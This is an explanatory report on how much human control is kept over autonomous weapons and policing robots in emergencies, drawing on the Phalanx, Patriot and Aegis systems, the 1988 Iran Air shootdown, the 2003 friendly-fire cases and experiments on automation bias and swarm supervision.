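# Human control over autonomous weapons and policing robots during emergencies

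## What counts as human control of an armed machine, and what counts as an emergency?

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Navies have had such guns since the 1980s to shoot down missiles. Police forces also use robots and drones, a few of which have carried a weapon or an explosive, though officers have mostly steered them by remote control. Lawyers, soldiers and engineers disagree about how much authority people should keep over such machines. Emergencies make the question harder because people then have the least time to watch what a machine is doing.

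When missiles are coming at a warship in the Red Sea, its last defence is the Phalanx, a giant Gatling gun that the US Navy has deployed since 1980. Normally a sailor controls it directly. If more missiles arrive than a person can track, the sailor can switch the gun to an automatic mode, in which it engages them faster than a human could and nobody approves the individual shots. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote American policy on autonomous weapons, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the Navy has used the Phalanx safely for decades.

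In July 2016, a gunman who had shot at police in Dallas was holding out inside a building. Officers fixed an explosive charge to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards him by remote control and set the charge off. People chose the target, steered the robot and triggered the explosion, so the machine made none of the selections itself.

Unlike the police robot, the ship's gun selects its own targets, but those targets are missiles, whereas the robot's target is a person. Asking only whether "a human was in control" misses most of the difference between the two cases.

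### The steps of an attack

Military writers call the sequence from finding a target to striking it the kill chain. A person can take part in any of its roughly seven steps: detect, identify, select, approve, fire, assess and stop.

Detection means that a radar, camera or lookout picks something up. Machines have long done this and few people object, but somebody still decides where the sensors search and for how long. Identification means working out what the object is, such as a missile or an airliner. A person can check the machine's label against other information, or people can set the criteria in advance. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, circles over an area for up to nine hours until it detects signals that match a stored library of enemy radars. Whoever compiled that library decided what would count as an enemy radar, perhaps months before the flight.

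Selection is choosing which object in view to attack. Approval is permission to use force against it. The two feel like a single act when one person does both, but a designer can split them by having the machine propose a target and a person approve it. For example, the American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can find and track targets by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call to engage or abort.

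Firing is the release of the weapon, and a machine may time it even when a person has made every earlier choice. Assessment is the check on whether the shot worked. A gun that assesses its own fire and shoots again has returned to the selection step without a person intervening.

The power to stop an attack comes last in the list, but a person can hold it throughout if the weapon has a working communications link and the attack lasts long enough. Often neither condition is met. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that uses image-recognition software to search for its target after launch, when nobody can overrule it.

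People also exercise control before the chain begins, when they design the weapon, test it, limit where it may operate and switch it on. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes this control by design from the "finger on the button", a last resort for ending an attack already under way. Much of the argument about emergencies concerns how far control by design can replace that last resort.

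### Three classes of weapon

Many writers take their vocabulary from *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons. The department sorts weapons by who selects the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may search for, track and rank targets, time the shot and home in by itself. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not "any tank of this model".

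An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The Phalanx in automatic mode is an example. In public debate, people tend to forget that supervised weapons are autonomous. The Dallas robot fits none of these classes, because it was a remotely operated vehicle carrying an explosive.

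Whether a weapon counts as autonomous doesn't depend on how sophisticated its software is. The Harpy dates from the early 1990s, and its manufacturer calls it an autonomous weapon.

The borders are less firm than the definitions suggest, because a weapon's class depends on how people use it as well as how engineers built it. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous only if its crew follows procedures that make it likely that nothing but the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, the current definitions do not settle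 whether a person or the swarm selected those targets.

A similar dispute surrounds the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. A 2021 United Nations report described its use against retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. The loss of a radio signal can therefore raise doubts about which class a weapon belongs to, even when its software has not changed.

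### Why "human in the loop" is not the American rule

A person is *in the loop* if each attack needs that person's approval, and *on the loop* if the machine proceeds unless the person stops it. The *Defense Primer* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with supervised ones, which is a useful but rough match. It calls weapons with no such supervision "out of the loop".

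Senior officers have taken the phrase for a rule. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise each engagement. Gregory Allen replied in a 2022 paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, that Pelini was simply wrong. Horowitz confirms that his office deliberately left the phrase out of the 2023 version of the policy. The department instead asks that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

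Horowitz's reason is that "loop" implies continuous oversight of each shot, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have. The word also fails to distinguish the commander who authorises a mission from the operator at the controls. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. American policy on nuclear weapons is an exception because it promises a human in the loop.

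Horowitz has a point about guided missiles, but "appropriate" is a vague standard for an operator to apply, and a decision a commander made hours earlier could satisfy it. The wording may also change, because the White House told the Pentagon in 2026 to review and update the directive within 90 days.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners wanted a tighter standard, "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. The standard requires that people, not computers, remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. The American government has consistently opposed the phrase, arguing that it implies a level of supervision many existing weapons do not meet. Negotiators in Geneva have worked with a looser formula,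 "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and their September 2026 report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

Liu and Xu find no universally accepted definition of meaningful human control. The most developed attempt is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. They observe that a person can be in the loop without being in control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on causes the shot without judging anything, and someone who has time to judge may still not understand what the weapon can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

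The **tracking condition** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Here, "respond" means that the system would behave differently if the facts or the reasons were different, an idea borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Behaving well on one occasion is therefore not enough. Suppose a commander would not fire with children near the target. A system that tracks this reason would detect any children there and hold fire, and would not report children who were absent.

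Their example of failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but somebody noticed that it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon could likewise have an excellent record because it relies on something that usually accompanies its targets. For the ship's gun, the test is whether it would hold fire if a friendly aircraft approached in the way a missile does. If it would not, a sailor at the switch makes up for the fault only if that sailor can see the mistake in time.

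A weapon can satisfy the condition by tracking the reasons of its designers, or of the legislators who set its limits, instead of its operator's. This makes the account workable for fast weapons, but it also allows a weapon to be under meaningful human control while serving a bad purpose.

The **tracing condition** concerns who answers for the result. *Meaningful human control* (2021) requires that at least one person who designs the system or works with it properly understand, both morally and technically, how it behaves, what it can do and what effects it may have. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who may be unable to make choices at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a sailor may be unable to judge each shot but still be answerable for switching the gun to automatic, provided the sailor knew what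 it would do. If the navy never explained how the gun treats aircraft, responsibility passes to the trainers or designers. Signing an authorisation form does not satisfy the condition if the signer did not understand the weapon.

Both conditions allow people to exercise control before the machine acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops that idea for software agents that take too many small actions for anyone to review. The person in charge sets in advance the rules, limits and triggers for calling a human, then inspects the results and revises the rules. Applied to weapons, the argument suggests that speed alone need not end human control. The weakness of this approach is that emergencies often create situations nobody foresaw, which rules set in advance don't cover.

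### Five emergencies, and the decision each one squeezes

People use the word "emergency" for at least five situations. These situations unfold at different speeds and put pressure on different people, so a justification that works for one may fail for another.

**Some attacks are too fast for human decision.** Missiles or drones arrive within seconds, or in numbers too large for anyone to track, so a person no longer approves each shot. Someone can still decide beforehand to switch on the automatic mode and may be able to stop it, but there is little time to notice a mistake.

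**A lost link** occurs when jamming, distance or a fault cuts the machine off from its operators. They may have had hours to plan the mission, but they can no longer approve a new target or call off an attack. Someone therefore has to decide before launch what the machine may do after losing contact. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final groups of targets, and the drones had software that let them adjust their flight and strike after losing the signal.

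**An urgent military need for equipment** arises when commanders want a weapon in the field before the usual checks are complete. Senior officials then have weeks or months to decide whether to approve it, and the US Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive their review. The operator may still have the usual time to decide whether to fire. But if the rush also reduces testing and training, fewer people understand the weapon, and the tracing condition becomes harder to meet.

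When police face **an imminent threat to life**, they have minutes, sometimes hours, to act, and the link to the robot usually works. Officers must judge under pressure whether force is necessary at all, including whether the gunman might surrender and whether someone would die if they waited. Whoever must approve the plan is also under pressure. A remotely operated robot can relieve some of this pressure because it can approach a suspect without putting an officer in the line of fire.

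In a **legally declared public emergency**, a government formally announces that a war, an uprising or a disaster threatens the nation, and takes on powers it does not normally have. Legislatures and courts may have less chance to examine what the government authorises, but operators have as much time to make decisions as before. Human rights treaties let states suspend some rights during such a period, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not let them suspend the right to life.

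Some of these emergencies occur together. During a missile attack under heavy jamming, operators can lose the ability both to approve each shot and to stop the weapon. A declared emergency may last for months without any police officer facing an armed suspect, so the declaration is no evidence that a machine had to act before a person could.

War and policing also have different rules on killing. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, according to a summary by Anews, a Turkish news outlet. Police are supposed to arrest people and bring them before a court. Under United Nations principles of 1990, officers may intentionally use lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to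 protect life. A soldier's decision can therefore rest on what a target is, such as an enemy tank or fighter, which a programmer can at least try to describe in advance. A police officer must judge what one person is doing now and whether anything short of killing would stop it.

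## What happens when an attack comes faster than a person can decide?

Computers have helped run air defences since the late 1950s, when the United States built SAGE. This network combined reports from radars around the edge of the country and showed operators which defences could reach an intruder. The operators then gave the order to engage. Engineers later automated the remaining steps, and according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the American military fielded weapons that could carry out every stage of an engagement. People still make decisions about these weapons, but mostly before an attack begins.

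### What people set beforehand

According to the U.S. Navy, the Phalanx gun searches for objects, assesses whether they are threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether the shots worked. It also stops firing by itself, according to the Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. The sailor mainly chooses the mode, and that choice authorises a short burst of fire. The gun fires 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute from a 1,550-round magazine, according to General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *PHALANX Close In Weapon System CIWS Product Brochure* (2024), so continuous fire would empty the magazine in 21 to 31 seconds.

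A crew can also switch the gun to automatic and still keep it from firing. When the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with missiles in 1988, one of its Phalanx guns was in automatic anti-aircraft mode with "hold fire" on, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The newest version has control stations where operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages it, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by RTX, the system's main contractor.

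Aegis is the radar, computers and displays that connect a warship's weapons. The radar follows many objects at once, and the computers give each a track number and share the tracks with other ships. The crew can enter rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, that select and adjust the system's automatic reactions, according to *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, an American specification for the manuals of such systems. A rule might cover anything that approaches from one sector above a certain speed. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, pointed out after the 1988 shooting that Aegis had never been advertised as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking.

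The Patriot is a land-based battery that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked on the system for the Army for many years, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode. People also decide in advance which flight profiles the computer should classify as a missile, which friendly radio codes to load and whether to keep the launchers ready.

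Hawley's main complaint is that Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence what the computer does next. Engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little friendly traffic to hit at that altitude, and commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted almost any risk. Patriot engages targets at lower altitudes, where airliners and friendly military aircraft also fly.

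### How many seconds are left

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives after 25,000 ÷ 300, or about 83 seconds. At 850 metres per second, it arrives after about 29 seconds. The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding, because the radar needs time to form a track, someone or something has to identify the missile, and the interceptor must fly out to meet it at a safe distance. The table subtracts the time these steps take. Its figures are round numbers for illustration and do not describe any real system.

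| Illustration: seconds available | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time from 25 km | 83 | 29 |
| Tracking and identification (assumed) | −10 | −10 |
| Last 6 km, too close for a safe interception (assumed) | −20 | −7 |
| Interceptor's flight to 6 km at 1,000 m/s (assumed) | −6 | −6 |
| Left for a decision | 47 | 6 |

A person with forty-seven seconds has enough time to ask a colleague a question. With six seconds, they can press a button but can't check much first. If four fast missiles arrived together, they would have a second and a half for each. Firing again after a miss would take more time.

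The result also depends heavily on the assumed detection distance of 25 km. Temperature, humidity, wind and the state of the sea all change how far away a ship's radar can start tracking a missile. CIMSEC, a forum for writing on naval affairs, reproduces Navy results from 20 live-fire exercises that show this variation. If the radar in the illustration found the fast missile at 15 km, the missile would arrive in 18 seconds, less than the 23 seconds the other steps take. The ship would need faster tracking or a weapon that works at closer range, because even removing the human decision would leave too little time.

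A propeller drone flying at 50 metres per second would take more than eight minutes to cover 25 km, which on the same assumptions would leave about six minutes for a decision. One slow drone is therefore no reason to skip human approval. If forty arrived together, a single operator would have about nine seconds for each, though a second operator would double that. More staff can sometimes make up for the number of attackers but not for their speed, and the usual claim that modern attacks are too fast for people doesn't separate the two problems.

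In theory, Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 had more time. Slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi ballistic missile and six to seven for another. But a battery detects a missile only after some of that time has passed, and Hawley considers a ballistic missile engagement too complex and too rushed for a person to take part in every step.

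### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Just before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet began descending towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and it seemed to be coming straight at them. They queried it with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio system that sends a coded signal which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

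*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) lists several contributory factors found by the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on missiles available worldwide, when they should have been based on the much narrower threat from Iraq. The descending Tornado met those criteria. Its IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not show. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the air traffic around them. They also had not loaded one of the two sets of codes that might have identified the Tornado.

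The crew had about one minute to decide. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they followed the rules of engagement. The board describes the crew as launching the missile, while Hawley's account implies that the battery was in automatic mode, but in either case people had time to prevent the shot and thought they had a reason not to.

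Commanders responded by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battalion's fire gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The director either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order removed the chance for a second look and the first available launcher fired. The missile switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

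Hawley traces the false track to electromagnetic interference. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggests a possible mechanism. When two similar radars in the same mode follow one aircraft, one of them can pick up the other's pulses and calculate a target that isn't there. False tracks were fairly common. Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with a Patriot unit, saw operators struggling with targets that sometimes did not exist and sometimes were American aircraft (quoted in The Register, 2004).

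The two shootings made up 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the war, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But the system also performed well at its main task, stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot crews engaged all nine, eight successfully and the ninth probably so, and none caused damage.

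The small number of enemy targets explains much of this. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for every missile the Patriots engaged. The Patriots mistakenly hit allied aircraft only twice, or about once in 20,000 flights, but those mistakes made up about one in five of their engagements. If the criteria had mistaken just one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, a crew would have seen about as many false targets as real ones. A mode suited to a mass attack, when most of what appears on the screen is hostile, is dangerous when almost everything is friendly.

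The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. A July 2003 Army briefing went further and advised crews to operate the Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Air Force had already taken away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Nobody launched another Patriot in that war, and nobody needed to. That was lucky, because ballistic missiles often arrive before a crew could get permission from another headquarters.

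The Army later added oversight to its firing procedure, included incidents like those of 2003 in the training and taught crews to question the computer's output. But it did not lengthen the training much, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews in operational tests were still making the same kinds of mistake, especially when something unexpected happened. He had warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some interest in being proved right, but the official inquiries support his diagnosis. A crew that has learned only to trust the computer provides no check on it, even if the crew controls the firing switch. Whether better training fixes this has to be judged from experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

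### Iran Air Flight 655

Requiring human approval before a weapon fires does not prevent every mistaken attack. In 1988 several people approved the shot that destroyed an airliner, although their ship's computer held data that should have made them hesitate.

On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the control room. At 10:17 an Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. The plane was 27 minutes late, and its route led towards the ship.

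The ship's radar detected the airliner about 87 km away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". About three minutes later, a supervisor reported an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, though the airliner was sending only a civilian code. The supervisor had left his equipment set to receive signals from the distance of Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, because the setting did not follow the aircraft automatically. The code he picked up probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

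From then on the crew treated the Airbus as a fighter. One officer jumped up and suggested that it might be commercial, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. When asked to agree to an engagement, the regional commander told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Nobody answered the warnings, most likely because the Airbus pilot was busy with air traffic control and not listening to the distress frequency. Rogers held off for a while because his equipment detected none of the emissions he expected from a fighter. Then, when the aircraft was about 28 km away or less, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending towards them. Twenty to thirty seconds later, Rogers decided to fire. The missiles killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

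The ship's recordings clearly showed that the Airbus had been climbing the whole time, and so did the small display in front of the petty officer who was reporting a descent. The investigators called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which someone already convinced that an attack is coming may reject data that don't fit. The air-warfare adviser could have checked the same figures on his own console, but he passed the report to Rogers as fact. Rogers was absorbed in the gunboat battle and relied on him.

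The regional commander agreed to the shot, the captain ordered it, and the missile supervisor asked for confirmation of the order before pressing the button. These approvals weren't independent, because the commander had no usable live data link and could not verify what the ship told him. If three people each had an even chance of catching an error independently, it would get past all of them one time in eight. If all three relied on one person's report, adding the second and third would hardly help.

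Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. But an automatic Aegis might still have shot down the airliner. The computers had the altitude right but could not recognise an Airbus, and an operator had already labelled it a presumed enemy. The automatic mode's next action would have depended on rules the crew had entered earlier, when they were just as worried about Iranian fighters.

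Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report that the aircraft was descending mattered. Crowe thought it probably didn't determine the decision to fire, because even a climbing aircraft at that distance could have attacked. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that it may have been pivotal. Crist's view fits better with Fogarty's finding that altitude was among the most useful signs that an aircraft meant no harm.

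Time pressure also explains only part of what happened. About seven minutes passed between detection and impact, and Rogers had three minutes and forty seconds to decide after he first learned of the aircraft. Two men on the Sides, a nearby American frigate, recalled identifying it as a civilian flight, and their captain judged it no threat to his ship. He made that judgment during the same few minutes, but he wasn't directing a gun battle and the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship.

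The Pentagon was judging its own people, and it lacked the flight recorder and the wreckage, which only Iran could have supplied. It disciplined nobody and assigned Iran much of the blame. Even so, the most damaging evidence came from the Navy's own tapes. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider adding altitude to the crew's large screens, which already showed everything else about a target, and to find a way to make the IFF setting follow the selected aircraft.

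### Approval in advance, and how far it stretches

Defenders of automatic fire can accept all of this and still argue that a person should approve the engagement against incoming munitions in advance, because requiring approval for each shot with six seconds left effectively means accepting the hit. Despite his criticism, Hawley agrees that a large missile attack calls for a high degree of automation. He writes that in such an attack, operators who distrust the system and keep interfering can do as much harm as those who trust it too much.

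The case is strongest for a weapon like the Phalanx. A missile has nobody on board, so a correct shot kills no one, and programmers can describe the missile fairly well by its speed and path. The gun protects one ship, and the crew on board can switch it out of automatic mode when the attack ends. A sailor who understands the gun can therefore answer for turning it on, as the tracing condition requires. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* describes similar reasoning in the Navy's ballistic missile defence, where commanders plan centrally and leave execution to individual units because there is so little time. American policy also exempts certain supervised defensive weapons from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

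The Phalanx's safety record, which Horowitz cited in 2025, counts in favour of approval in advance, although crews rarely use the automatic mode, so it has had few chances to go wrong. But such approval is only as good as what people knew when they gave it. The officials who set the Patriot's criteria had not adjusted them to Iraq, and the Tornado's crew died partly for that reason. Before switching to automatic, a commander would need to ask how much friendly and civilian traffic is nearby, whether the criteria suit this enemy and what happens if an aircraft's IFF fails, rather than rely on a general belief that the system works.

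Critics object that the argument won't stay limited to munitions, and the Tornado case supports them. The Patriot had no air defence role in that war and was allowed to fire only at ballistic missiles or, in self-defence, at anti-radiation missiles, yet it shot down a jet with two people in it. In practice, permission to shoot at missiles is permission to shoot at whatever the computer classifies as a missile, so a "munitions only" rule protects people only as well as the computer classifies targets.

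Engineers and commanders also widen the list of targets on purpose. General Dynamics lists helicopters, small aircraft and fast boats among the Phalanx's targets, and all of these can carry people. Automatic fire is harder to justify against a boat, because one closing at 20 metres per second leaves a sailor minutes to identify it with cameras. The use of Patriot's automatic mode has spread too. Its logic was suited to nuclear war, but the Army found it useful against Scud missiles in 1991 and by 2003 was relying on it where many allied aircraft were flying.

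A side that means only to defend itself can also end up attacking. In a third incident in 2003, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery, injuring nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Both sides were defending themselves. If both had been automatic, each could have treated the other's defensive move as the start of an attack, with no person to recognise an ally.

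The argument is harder to justify for planned attacks, because an attacker usually chooses when to begin. Ukraine's operators, for instance, had time to select their targets in the June 2025 raid on Russian airfields. A commander who launches weapons to hunt for targets that nobody has yet seen may later say, truthfully, that the targets appeared too briefly for a person to approve. But the commander created that shortage of time by launching the weapons.

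## How well do people supervise machines under time pressure?

The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had about a minute to decide whether the computer was wrong. Such accidents can't show how often people accept a machine's mistakes, because nobody counts the times an operator correctly overruled the machine and nothing happened. Researchers can count both in experiments. Trained people do better in these experiments than the accidents suggest, but most of the experiments involve an easier task than stopping a weapon that is already firing.

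### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

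People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. But these figures measure reliance rather than error, since someone who follows good advice to change a wrong answer has used the machine well.

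The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in untimed practice rounds, when guessing would have produced 2.5. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, so their behaviour is a poor guide to a trained operator's. The effect of time pressure is also hard to isolate. People switched answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds allowed less time, hid more of the aircraft and always came last.

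In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to check the advice, cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

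Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, though they admit they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets they invited completed the survey, and the public had taken the test three years earlier, when AI tools were less familiar. The cadets also identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice, against 52 per cent for the public, although the gap in test results remained after adjusting for practice scores.

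The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. These figures look inflated, because the analysis probably includes trials in which cadets were right, the AI's advice matched their answer, and they kept it. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, 44 per cent of them with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials with advice, and the analysis includes 516.

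The test was also easier than a weapon operator's job. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot operator sees the computer's symbol first. The test could also measure only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and not errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Failing to act is the more worrying mistake with an automatic weapon, because its supervisor has to interrupt it.

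### Following a robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tried to create some of the alarm of a real emergency, which online tests lack because participants don't expect a mistake to hurt them. Volunteers followed an "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The team then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

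*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes an experiment in which all 26 participants followed a robot during a realistic simulated emergency, including the half who had just watched it blunder. Smaller follow-up trials brought the total to 42 volunteers. People began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. The researchers guessed that time pressure led people to see the robot as an authority figure.

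The volunteers may have followed the robot for reasons other than trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several that the researchers raised: the volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought that following the robot was part of the experiment. They were evacuees, mostly students, with no duty to supervise the robot, so the result doesn't show how a trained operator would behave. Still, seeing a machine fail may not make people wary of it when an alarm goes off a few minutes later, so warning crews about a weapon's past faults may achieve less than commanders hope.

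### One person and a hundred robots

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called OFFSET to develop large groups of drones and ground robots for use in city streets. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on one team's final field exercise, in which a single "swarm commander" directed the machines through a virtual-reality display and did not drive individual vehicles. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the job to that of a quarterback in American football, who picks a prepared play and adjusts it before the team carries it out.

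Adams collected data for about ten days, using body sensors to estimate the commander's workload and asking for ratings every ten minutes. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander completed the missions and never reported feeling unable to continue. Adams told Oregon State University that the overloads lasted three to five minutes and typically came at times of high stress, such as a day of 29-mile-an-hour winds.

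A few minutes of overload matter little in a three-hour mission, but in an air attack they could take up most of the engagement, which lasted about seven minutes on the Vincennes. Completing the mission also doesn't show that the commander would have noticed if one vehicle in a hundred was about to attack the wrong thing. A commander who divided all three hours equally among a hundred vehicles could give each one 108 seconds. Although one person commanded the vehicles, colleagues charged batteries, pulled robots out of the rain and fixed software on the spot. The exercise shows that a commander can do the job with a system their own team built, but not how often an ordinary operator would miss something. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team's test of whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

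In combat, the number of machines to watch can also change abruptly. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Changes of two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy. When the number rose by eight or more, accuracy was lower than when it stayed the same. After small reductions, people tended to find the task harder than after no change, perhaps because the earlier effort had not worn off.

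The study had only 34 participants, recruited online, and software could usually spot a missing drone by itself. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that someone who can supervise twelve drones can supervise twenty a moment later.

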